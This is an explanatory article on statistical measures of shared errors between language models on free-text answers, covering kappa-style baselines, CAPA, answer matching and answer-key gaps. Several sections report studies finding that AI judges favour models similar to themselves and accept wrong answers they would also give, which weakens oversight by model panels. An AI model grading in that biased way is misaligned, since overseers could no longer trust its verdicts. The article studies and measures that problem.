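# Measuring shared errors and similarity between language models on free-text answers

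## What does it mean for two models to share mistakes beyond chance?

Two language models share mistakes beyond chance when they fail on the same questions, or give the same wrong answers, more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Measuring this requires knowing what counts as a mistake, what counts as the same answer, and how much agreement chance alone would produce. On a multiple-choice test, the list of options determines all three. People ordinarily use language models for free text, which has no such list, so researchers have to work out all three themselves. Most methods for comparing free-text answers are adapted from methods for multiple choice.

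Comparing two models' mistakes measures their functional similarity, which is how alike their outputs are for the same inputs. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with representational similarity, which compares the activations inside the two networks. Models with quite different internals can produce the same outputs, so high functional similarity does not imply high representational similarity. Functional measures need no access to a model's internals, so they also work on commercial systems. The survey covers these measures only for classification, where both models choose from the same fixed classes and their outputs can be compared directly.

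### Why shared mistakes matter

Developers increasingly use language models to grade, check and outvote other models. The case for voting goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than chance and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far this holds for nine models from seven families. On each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority label of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The models' majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the same models erred independently. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors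 were independent.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates that n judges with an average error correlation of r carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli's panel of nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes it equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from small open-weight models, which makes those ten equivalent to about 3.5. The figure describes lost information and does not mean that three or four judges could replace the ten.

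More accurate judges still share errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies, on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. Each was 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, while the majority vote of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would be right about 98% of the time.

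A similar problem arises when one model checks another. A judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges therefore overrate models less accurate than themselves, and that more accurate models share more errors even when their developers and architectures differ. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that the gain from having one model verify another's solutions shrinks as the two models' solutions become more alike. According to Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, an extra reviewer with the same weaknesses adds only nominal redundancy.

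*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on 6 of 198 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Closer inspection confirmed four of the six as genuine shared errors. On one question about counting revolutions, all four models set up the accelerating phase in the same way and got 2500, while the recorded answer is 3536, so a check that relies on disagreement could not catch the error.

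### Why raw agreement misleads

The obvious measure is overlap. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), separate review sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, and sessions of different models shared 37–46%. This is consistent with the idea that different models miss different problems, but the paper cautions that overlap also falls when one model finds more problems than the other.

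Overlap between test results has the same weakness because it depends on the models' accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of questions and their successes and failures are unrelated. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so their results match on 82%. The results of two unrelated models with 50% accuracy match on only 25% + 25% = 50%. The first pair looks much more similar, but only because its models are more accurate.

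The usual remedy is the kappa form, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to measure agreement between human raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance baseline) / (1 − chance baseline)

The chance baseline is the agreement expected from two models that are independent in some stated sense. The measure divides the observed agreement above that baseline by the maximum possible agreement above it. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Every measure of this form depends on the chosen definitions of agreement and independence.

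### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied the kappa form to mistakes. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks see as people do, and accuracy could not tell them, because two systems can fail equally often on entirely different pictures. Their measure, error consistency, counts two systems as agreeing on a question when both are right or both are wrong. If the accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the chance baseline is

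p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

which is the calculation behind the 82% and the 50%.

The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with other people. The highest value, 0.79, came from two networks with different designs and depths. Consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of the experiments. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that having such networks vote would therefore help less than one would hope. They treated shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems share a strategy.

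Now suppose that two language models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and that each is right on 60.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model A right** | 40 | 20 |
| **Model A wrong** | 20 | 20 (same wrong answer on 10) |

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 40 questions and both are wrong on 20, so their observed agreement is 0.60. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Error consistency is therefore (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17.

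*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful way to interpret kappa. When the two accuracies are equal, kappa is the share of responses that one model would have to copy from the other to produce the observed agreement, if it responded independently the rest of the time. The two models in the example agree as often as they would if one had copied the other's successes and failures on a sixth of the questions.

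This interpretation does not hold when the models' accuracies differ. Two models with accuracies of 90% and 50% can match on at most 60% of questions. Their chance baseline is 0.50, so error consistency cannot exceed 0.20, however closely their errors are related. Error consistency is always 0 if exactly one model is perfect, and undefined if both are.

The estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues with a true value of 0.5, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. Such intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so 100 questions would give a width of around 0.4, which is too wide to distinguish the 0.17 in the example from zero.

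The chance baseline treats every question as equally hard, so two models that fail together because some questions are difficult for everyone will score above zero. The size of this effect varies. In Kohli's main dataset, differences in difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer division of the items. This suggests that shared errors in that dataset mostly have other causes, but error consistency alone cannot separate those causes from question difficulty.

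### CAPA

Error consistency has a more specific defect for language models. It counts two models as agreeing when they choose different wrong options, which happens often with four options but cannot happen with two. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) to correct this. CAPA keeps the form of kappa but changes both of its terms.

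Its observed agreement is the average probability, over all questions, that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from the probabilities it assigns to the options. For each question, this probability is the sum, over all options, of the product of the two models' probabilities for that option. Calculating observed agreement doesn't require an answer key.

The chance baseline does need one. Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the models assign to the correct option. If every question has m options, the baseline is

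p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

CAPA's estimate of chance agreement has two parts. The first is agreement on the right answer. The second is agreement on the same wrong answer, calculated by assuming that an independent model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. For a question with m options, this assumption gives a factor of 1 / (m − 1), which CAPA averages over the questions when the number of options varies.

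Cohen's original kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each category. This makes sense when a category means the same thing throughout, as a medical diagnosis does. But option B on one question has nothing to do with option B on the next, and shuffling the options wouldn't change the test. There are no category frequencies to estimate, so wrong answers are assumed to be spread evenly instead. Leaving out the division by m − 1 would be worse, because it would assume that two independent models always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong.

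Real models do not spread their wrong answers evenly, as this assumes. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where an even spread predicts a third. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this excess may come from wrong options that nearly every model tends to choose, and Tieman and Markou warn that raw agreement depends on how strongly such options attract models in general. A positive CAPA therefore does not prove that a particular pair shares a weakness that other models lack.

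Using probabilities can change the result considerably. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, while the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is correct only on the first question. Both models pick the same option both times, so error consistency is 1. CAPA is only 0.21, because the models differ in how sure they are and would often disagree if they sampled their answers from these probabilities.

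Goel and colleagues used CAPA to show that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that CAPA was higher among more accurate models. This is consistent with what Kim and colleagues found using a different measure.

When only the chosen answers are known, each chosen option gets a probability of 1 and the rest get 0. The 100 questions then give these results.

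| | Error consistency | CAPA, four options |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | (40 + 20) / 100 = 0.60 | (40 + 10) / 100 = 0.50 |
| Chance baseline | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 / 3 = 0.413 |
| Result | 0.08 / 0.48 = 0.17 | 0.087 / 0.587 = 0.15 |

The two measures differ in how they treat the 20 questions that both models got wrong. Error consistency counts all 20 as agreement, although the models gave different wrong answers on 10 of them. CAPA counts only the 10 on which the answers match, and it lowers the chance baseline accordingly. Because observed agreement and chance agreement are both lower under CAPA, the two results are close in this example, but they can differ more. If the models had given the same wrong answer on all 20 questions, CAPA would be 0.32, and if they had never done so, it would be −0.02. Error consistency would be 0.17 in both cases.

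CAPA does not measure only shared failure either, because, as Tieman and Markou point out, it counts agreement whether the models are right or wrong. In the example, observed agreement exceeds chance by 8.7 percentage points, and 4 of those points come from questions that both models got right.

The result also depends on the number of options. With ten options per question instead of four, two independent models would choose the same wrong answer less often, so the same counts give a chance baseline of 0.378 and a CAPA of 0.20. A free-text question has no number of options to put into the formula. For answers that must match a reference exactly, Goel and colleagues set the wrong-answer part of the baseline to zero.

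## Why is chance agreement undefined for free-text answers?

On a multiple-choice test, chance agreement can be calculated from the models' accuracies and the number of options. Free-text questions have no fixed answer categories, no ready-made test of whether two answers are the same, and usually no complete list of right answers. A chance baseline for free text therefore requires an extra assumption about how often unrelated models would give the same answer.

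### What free text leaves out of the formula

CAPA's chance baseline has one part for agreement on the right answer, p̄₁p̄₂, and one for agreement on the same wrong answer. The second part divides by the number of wrong options, m − 1, which is undefined for free-text questions because they have no fixed set of options. When Tieman and Markou compared CAPA with their own measure of shared errors, they used only the eight benchmarks with fixed options because they considered CAPA undefined for those with numeric answers.

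If every question had the same possible answers, as when two models sort photographs of animals into fixed classes, counting how often each model gives each answer could replace the division. For such tasks, Goel and colleagues suggest that the baseline could use each model's average probability for each wrong class instead of spreading probability evenly across the wrong classes. Free-text answers rarely recur across questions. "Ottawa" may be a common wrong answer to one question and make no sense as an answer to the next, so its frequency over the whole test is of little use for estimating chance agreement.

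Agreement is also harder to establish. Two models agree on a multiple-choice question when both choose B, but if one writes "2500" and the other "about 2,500 revolutions", deciding whether the answers match requires a rule. Different kinds of answers need different rules, so Tieman and Markou split the mixed benchmark BBEH-mini into multiple-choice, numeric and other short-answer questions. CAPA's use of probabilities has the same problem, because a language model spreads its probability over an enormous number of possible texts, many of which express the same answer in different words.

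The last missing item is a complete list of right answers. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) built a set of Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to different senses of one word. One answer is *advocaat*, which is a football coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog, and the Dutch word for a lawyer. They checked by hand that each puzzle had a single intended answer, but during error analysis they still found valid alternatives for seven puzzles and added them to the key. If two models give the same valid answer and the key lacks it, they appear to share an error.

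The first half of the formula also fails when a question has several right answers. The product p̄₁p̄₂ is the probability that both models are right, which equals the probability that they give the same right answer only if the question has one right answer. Suppose a question has four right answers, all equally likely. Two unrelated models with 60% accuracy would both be right 36% of the time but give the same right answer only 9% of the time.

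### Setting chance agreement on wrong answers to zero

Goel and colleagues do offer a version of CAPA for answers that a program compares with a reference answer by exact or fuzzy matching. They reason that two independent models choosing from an unlimited set of answers will almost never coincide by chance. They therefore drop the wrong-answer part of the baseline, which leaves

chance baseline = accuracy₁ × accuracy₂

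For free-text answers, observed agreement becomes the share of questions on which the two models give the same answer. It ignores the models' confidence because probabilities over whole texts are hard to compare.

In the 100-question example from the previous section, each model is right on 60 questions. Both are right on 40, and they give the same wrong answer on 10, so observed agreement is 0.50. The table shows the effect of changing only the number of options while keeping these answers fixed.

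| Possible answers | Chance baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 options | 0.36 + 0.16 / 3 = 0.413 | 0.087 / 0.587 = 0.15 |
| 10 options | 0.36 + 0.16 / 9 = 0.378 | 0.122 / 0.622 = 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.36 + 0 = 0.360 | 0.140 / 0.640 = 0.22 |

The measured similarity rises by almost half, although the models' behavior is the same in all three cases. Some increase is justified, because ten matching wrong answers are more surprising if the models could have written anything than if they had only three wrong options. But the full increase to 0.22 is justified only if unrelated models would almost never have given the same wrong answer.

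The result also depends on how a program decides whether two wrong answers match, because comparing each answer with the reference only establishes whether it is right. If the program missed five of the ten matching pairs of wrong answers because they were worded differently, observed agreement would fall to 0.45 and the result to 0.14.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice answers and named free-text similarity as an open task, noting that existing measures for comparing texts are too sensitive to syntax and style. In their study of judges, they worked around this problem by asking 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions in 14 fields, both with and without options. The judges graded the free-text answers, but the researchers calculated the similarity between judge and model from the multiple-choice answers. This assumes that two models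 which choose similar options would also write similar answers. Most models ranked in nearly the same order of accuracy in both formats, but two models can keep their ranks and still make different mistakes when the options are removed.

### How often unrelated models give the same wrong answer

The collision rate is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question, drawn from different sources, match. For a question with four options, it is one third if wrong answers are spread evenly across the three incorrect options. The free-text version of CAPA sets the collision rate to zero.

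For some questions, chance agreement is probably close to zero because a model can give many different wrong answers. The Dutch puzzles also leave the choice of word open, but even they have tempting wrong answers. For the *advocaat* puzzle, van Noord and Voors point out that *Kardinaal* fits the drink and the profession, *Boer* fits the coach and the profession, and *Rose* fits the coach and the drink. A model that neglects one clue could easily give one of these three words.

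Multiple-choice tests provide clear evidence that wrong options can draw models away from the right answer. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) kept the questions and right answers the same and varied the popularity of the wrong options. In one variant, accuracy fell sharply even on questions that the same model had just answered correctly without any options. In 99.8% of the errors on those questions, the model chose an option more popular than the right answer. That percentage depends partly on how many such options the variant offered, so the fall in accuracy is stronger evidence. The models had answered these questions correctly in free text, so the options themselves must have led them to the wrong answers. This limits what the experiment implies about free-text errors.

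*The One-Word Census* (2026) gives more direct evidence about free-text answers. It covers 105 models from more than twenty developers, each prompted to choose one answer where many would be equally valid. On one prompt, 95% of all answers were "oak". Two answers drawn at random from that pool would both be "oak" about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). The models' second choices were also concentrated. Among condiments other than ketchup, 91% of the answers were "mustard".

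None of these answers is wrong, so the census does not measure collision rates. But if ketchup were the only right answer to some question, and the models' wrong answers followed the same pattern, two wrong answers would match at least 83% of the time (0.91 × 0.91), even with an unlimited choice of answers. Mistakes about facts may well be more varied than favourite condiments, but the number of possible answers is still a poor guide to the number that models actually give.

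In the 100-question example, a collision rate of 0.5 would raise the baseline to 0.44 and lower the result from 0.22 to 0.11. A rate of 0.83 would lower it to 0.01. The two models' answers alone are not enough to determine the correct rate, because it depends on what unrelated models would do.

Assuming a collision rate of zero distorts similarity most when models are often wrong. Suppose two independent models each have 30% accuracy on questions where the collision rate is actually 0.5. They would agree on a right answer 9% of the time and on a wrong one 24.5% of the time. With the collision rate set to zero, their similarity would be (0.335 − 0.09) / 0.91 = 0.27, when it should be 0. For two models with 90% accuracy, the same mistake produces a similarity of only 0.03. A study using this baseline could therefore find that weaker models are more alike simply because they make more errors.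 On the Dutch puzzles, no open-weight model exceeded 39.3% accuracy, and many scored below 20%.

### Does a tempting wrong answer belong to chance?

Researchers disagree about whether matches on tempting wrong answers should count as chance agreement, and a better estimate of the collision rate would not settle this. Suppose most models that fail the *advocaat* puzzle answer *Kardinaal*. If two of them give that answer, one could say that they share an error, or that the puzzle leads almost any model to that answer, so the match is no evidence that these two are especially similar.

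Tieman and Markou take the second view. Their baseline includes how likely models are to give each wrong answer to a question, which they estimate from the other models in their sample. This suits their aim of finding which pairs of models fail together more than other pairs do. In the 100-question example, the two models gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 20 questions that both got wrong. If other models' wrong answers to those questions also match half the time, these two models don't share mistakes more often than other pairs do.

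The objection is that a shared mistake is harmful no matter how many other models make it. Someone who uses one model to check another needs to know how often the checker will accept a wrong answer. If every model wrongly answers *Kardinaal*, adding more models will not expose the error. Yet a baseline that accounts for how tempting a wrong answer is rises along with the observed agreement, so there can be almost no excess agreement on questions where a panel of models is least able to correct itself.

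*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Its chance baseline shuffles the models' wrong choices across questions while preserving how often each model wrongly chooses each letter. The paper used this baseline instead of a fixed collision rate of one third because models tend to favour certain option positions. Agreement caused by a general preference for option C then counts as chance, but agreement caused by a particular wrong answer that attracts both models on one question still counts as a shared error. The evidence of sharing beyond this baseline was limited, and one comparison with only 12 shared errors was not statistically significant. The same shuffle would help little with free text because it would mostly pair answers to unrelated questions, which hardly ever match, so the baseline would drop back to nearly zero.

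The paper gives three possible reasons for the errors its models shared: biases from similar training data, common misconceptions, and flaws in the questions. If the recorded answer is wrong and the models agree on the right one, they share no failure, so subtracting their agreement as part of the baseline does no harm. If the models have all learned the same misconception, subtracting their agreement hides the problem the measurement was meant to find. The answers look the same in both cases. Tieman and Markou acknowledge a related limit of their own measure, which cannot separate blind spots that two models share from a shared tendency to give particular wrong answers.

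The choice of baseline should therefore depend on how the similarity score will be used. Leaving tempting wrong answers out of the baseline, so that they count as shared errors, makes more sense when judging whether two models' agreement is good evidence that they are right. It makes more sense to include them when comparing how alike different pairs of models are. A similarity of 0.2 can mean quite different things under the two definitions.

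### Correcting some agreement figures and leaving others

Researchers who collect both fixed labels and free-text answers sometimes correct agreement on the labels for chance but report agreement on the free text uncorrected. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong et al., 2026) did this for human raters. Its benchmark uses short clips filmed from a person's own point of view, and the task is to describe the person's immediate goal, its role in the larger activity, and the next action. Three raters watched 320 clips. For each description, they first judged whether the clip allowed an answer, then wrote one if it did.

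The first judgement is a yes-or-no label, so its chance baseline is easy to calculate. Raters considered the immediate goal answerable 91.6% of the time. Two labels drawn at random at that rate would agree 0.916² + 0.084² = 85% of the time. Pan and colleagues corrected for this chance agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The raw agreement in the table is calculated from their published rates and kappas.

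| | Judged answerable | Raw agreement on answerability | Fleiss' kappa | Similarity of written answers, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate goal | 91.6% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Role in the activity | 84.9% | 89% | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Next action | 70.8% | 77% | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Correcting for chance reduces the raters' 95% agreement on whether they could identify the goal to a kappa of 0.68. The written answers have no equivalent correction. Their score of 0.79 is the average similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, between raters who both considered the clip answerable. Two people describing the same kitchen scene will probably mention some of the same objects even if they disagree about what the cook is trying to do, so their answers would score above zero by an unknown amount. The two figures therefore don't show that the raters agreed more about the goal than about whether they could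 identify it.

The figure for the next action is also hard to interpret because raters could suggest up to three actions, and the calculation compared each suggestion with the most similar one on the other rater's list. Longer lists offer more opportunities for a close match, which raises the similarity expected by chance. But low similarity does not necessarily mean that anyone was wrong, because 32.8% of the clips had more than one reasonable continuation. Similarly, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 30 out of 100 for matching the recorded next action and 73 for suggesting a feasible one. Different judge models produced the two scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Pan and colleagues concluded that some answers that did not match may still have been reasonable.

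## What counts as an error when there is no fixed answer set?

On a free-text question, an answer that differs from the recorded one may still be right, so someone has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. Every measure of shared errors depends on that decision because it determines each model's accuracy and which questions both models get wrong. Changing the grading rule can raise or lower the measured similarity of two models even when their answers stay the same.

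### Answer matching

Answer matching leaves the decision to a language model that has the reference answer, which is the answer that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct. It has three steps:

1. The model under test receives the question without any options and writes an answer. If it reasons at length first, only its final answer goes on to grading.
2. A second model, the matcher, receives the question, the reference answer and the response.
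3. The matcher outputs 1 if the response gives the same answer as the reference in the context of the question, and 0 if it does not.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) published their matcher's instructions in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. To match, a response must contain at least as much information as the reference. It may use different words, add other possible correct answers or be more specific, so "Labrador" matches a reference of "dog". A number must be within 1% of the reference. The matcher does not assess whether the response is correct, only whether it matches the reference.

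This differs from the usual way of using a model as a judge. There, the judge sees only the question and the response, and has to determine whether the response is correct, which can be almost as hard as answering the question. A matcher only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit. Matching loses this advantage on some tasks. If a question asks for any network of points that contains a loop, finding a loop in the response is easy, but deciding whether two large networks have the same structure can be very hard.

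Chandak and colleagues first compared the grading methods on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose answers a rule-based program can check reliably. They graded one model's responses with each method and measured how well the grades agreed with the program's.

| Grading method | Agreement with the program (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) | 0.98 |
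| Answer matching with Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with the model assessing each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

Scott's π has the kappa form, and its chance baseline comes from the average share of answers that the two graders mark as right.

Measuring shared errors requires identifying which answers are wrong, and a grading method can estimate accuracy well without doing this reliably. In the row where the model assessed each option separately, the method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the estimate of about 52% from answer matching. But with roughly half the answers right, a π of 0.43 means that the method's verdict was wrong on more than a quarter of the questions.

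MATH answers are mostly numbers and formulas, so for answers in ordinary language Chandak and colleagues used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a selection of high-quality GPQA questions. Two of the researchers independently graded responses from four models by different developers, 800 to MMLU-Pro questions and 792 to GPQA-Diamond questions. They used web searches and calculators, and spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA-Diamond question. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without the multiple-choice options and whether it had only one correct answer. The comparison included only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that met both criteria.

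The methods ranked in the same order as on MATH. The larger matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the other human did, and small matchers came close. Judges without the reference did clearly worse, and multiple choice did even worse. In more than 80% of their errors, the strongest judges accepted a wrong answer.

These results support answer matching, but they don't show whether the reference answers are correct. The questions were too specialised for the human graders to answer themselves, so the graders, like the matcher, compared each response with the reference. Their agreement with the matcher shows only that models can make this comparison. The selection process also removed many questions in law, psychology and history, so the remaining set favours technical subjects. The errors two models share on this set may be weak evidence of how they fail in those three fields.

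### Degrees of correctness

A matcher that outputs only 0 or 1 must give quite different answers the same score. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts answers into eight classes, from best to worst. The table uses one of its examples, a request to name three cities in Europe, and assumes that the reference answer is "Paris, Rome and Madrid".

| Class | Meaning | Example |
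|---|---|---|
| Exact | Repeats the reference | Paris, Rome and Madrid |
| Equivalent | Same meaning in other words | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
| Alternative-correct | A different answer that is also right | Berlin, Vienna and Oslo |
| Overinclusive-valid | Right, with accurate additions | The three cities and where each one lies |
| Partial | Only some of what the question asks for | Paris and Rome |
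| Overinclusive-invalid | Right, with a false addition | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| Invalid | Any other mistake | The Rhine, the Danube and the Seine |
| Contradictory | Conflicts with the reference or the question's premise | Europe has no cities |

The top three classes count as about equally good. Yotkova and colleagues let users reorder neighbouring classes, such as partial and overinclusive-valid, to suit an application. For example, someone asking for a medicine's ingredients may prefer a full list with needless detail to a short list that leaves out an ingredient.

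Common grading rules differ in which answers they count as correct. Exact matching, which compares the answer's text with the reference, accepts only the top class unless the answer key lists alternatives. The matcher of Chandak and colleagues also accepts equivalent and overinclusive-valid answers. It rejects partial answers. It also rejects alternative-correct answers because they don't match the reference, so the comparison kept only questions with one correct answer. Its instructions leave it unclear how to grade overinclusive-invalid answers. For example, "Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo" contains everything in the reference, and the instructions don't require the matcher to check the rest.

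The classes are not easy to apply. Yotkova and colleagues built a dataset of 8,827 answers with the help of a language model, and people relabelled 1,638 of them. The human and model labels had a kappa of 0.78. Kappa was 0.88 when weighted to penalise large differences in rank more heavily, which suggests that most disagreements were between classes close together in the order. Any cut-off between right and wrong falls between two neighbouring classes, so grading is least reliable near the cut-off.

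Their automatic measure of correctness has the same weakness. It turns the question and each answer into a statement, then uses a model to estimate whether the reference statement implies the response statement and vice versa. The score weights the first direction at 0.85 and the second at 0.15. An exact answer scored higher than an invalid one in 98% of comparisons. But an answer with accurate additions scored higher than one with false additions in only 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Language models often add unrequested explanations, so this distinction comes up frequently.

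Changing the cut-off can alter a similarity score considerably. Suppose that four of the 10 matching wrong answers in the 100-question example are partial. If the grader accepts them, each model's accuracy rises from 60% to 64%, and the number of matching wrong answers falls to six. With a collision rate of zero, the free-text version of CAPA falls from 0.22 to 0.15. The models still give the same answer on 50 questions, so the score falls only because the grader now counts four of their shared errors as correct.

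### Incomplete answer keys

An incomplete answer key has the opposite effect. Suppose that on five of the 40 questions that both models answer correctly, they give the same valid answer, which the key omits. The grader marks both wrong, so the number of matching wrong answers appears to rise from 10 to 15.

The table shows the effect on two measures. The first, correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA), is the share of answer pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer, counting only pairs where at least one model is wrong. The second is the free-text version of CAPA with a collision rate of zero.

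| | Original grading | Five valid answers missing from the key | Four partial answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 60% | 55% | 64% |
| Same wrong answer | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| At least one model wrong | 60 | 65 | 56 |
| CWA | 10 / 60 = 0.17 | 15 / 65 = 0.23 | 6 / 56 = 0.11 |
| Free-text CAPA | 0.14 / 0.64 = 0.22 | 0.1975 / 0.6975 = 0.28 | 0.0904 / 0.5904 = 0.15 |

All three columns use the same model answers, yet CWA is about twice as high in the middle column as in the last. The effect is different when only one of the two models gives a correct answer that is missing from the answer set. Only that model is then marked wrong, and five such cases would lower CWA to 10/65, or 0.15. Missing answers therefore inflate measured similarity most for models that tend to find the same alternatives.

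Van Noord and Voors found that the answer key for their Dutch word puzzles lacked seven valid answers. Across all their experiments, models gave 18,866 different answers that were marked wrong, too many to check by hand. The researchers checked all such answers from three models and one person, and found four of the missing answers. They found the other three by checking another 532 answers that had each occurred at least six times. Rescoring all the experiments with the seven answers added changed the accuracies only slightly.

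For shared errors between strong models, however, a few additions to the answer key can matter more. One puzzle had the clues "a caregiver", "a member of a religious order" and "a family member". The key had *zuster* (sister), but *broeder* (brother) fits just as well, and both GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it. Both models also answered *vak* (a field or trade) on a puzzle where the key had *discipline*. In the runs the researchers examined, Sol had only 28 answers marked wrong, so it could share at most 28 errors with Luna. At least two of those 28 answers were correct and given by both models.

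Better models also had a higher share of valid answers among those marked wrong. Three of Sol's 28 answers marked wrong were valid, as were three of Luna's 47. Fietje 2 Instruct, a much weaker Dutch model, had 188 answers marked wrong, none of them valid. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because when a model makes few real errors, faults in the answer key account for a larger share of its apparent errors. Some of the apparent rise in shared errors among more accurate models could come from such faults. Reviewing the most frequent wrong answers is a sensible precaution for similarity studies, because a valid answer missing from the key distorts the results most when many models give it.

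Researchers should count blank answers separately from wrong answers. Luna left 17 puzzles blank and Sol left seven because they reached the limit on output length before settling on an answer. They failed to solve those puzzles, but they did not give a wrong word. A program that compares answers as text would count two blanks as the same wrong answer, even though both models had only reached the length limit.

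### When the grader makes the same mistake

A judge without a reference answer can also hide shared errors, because it accepts the mistakes that it would make itself. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions as right or wrong from their own knowledge. They compared the share of each model's answers that a judge accepted with the CAPA similarity between that judge and that model, and found that judges favour models similar to themselves.

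A model's similarity to the judge was strongly correlated with the score the judge gave it, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the judges. Some correlation is expected, because capable judges resemble other capable models, which deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used partial correlation, which measures the relationship that remains after accounting for each model's accuracy. The partial correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for all nine judges. The weakest result, for Llama-3.3-70B, had a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.60, so the size of the effect for a single judge is quite uncertain.

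A language model judging free-text answers can rank two models differently than multiple-choice scoring does. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to be correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, with 51% against 41%.

The control for accuracy is imperfect because it used those multiple-choice results. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models did particularly well on free-text answers, so some of the extra credit that judges from these families gave to models from their own family may have been deserved. This explanation works less well for the Llama and Ministral judges, which showed the same tendency. Goel and colleagues also found that judges accepted too many wrong answers compared with a panel of five models that could see which options were right. All five also served as judges in the main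 experiment, so the lack of reference answers probably explains much of the difference, rather than a lack of grading ability.

Measuring similarity on the multiple-choice versions is also a problem because the options can change the mistake a model makes. Chandak and colleagues describe a question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen gas doubles its volume, where the correct answer is zero. Without options, Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K. With options, it calculated 2.88 J/K, found no such option and chose the closest, 3.2 J/K. A model that had calculated 3.5 J/K could have chosen the same option. The two models would then share an error on the multiple-choice test but not in free text.

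A judge's own mistakes also distort measurements of similarity between other models. Suppose a judge without a reference grades the 100-question example and makes the same mistake as both models on six of their 10 matching wrong answers. It accepts those six, which leaves four matching errors among the 54 questions where it marks at least one model wrong. CWA falls from 0.17 to 0.07. Such a judge is most likely to miss the mistakes that most models make, so the method works worst where shared errors are most common.

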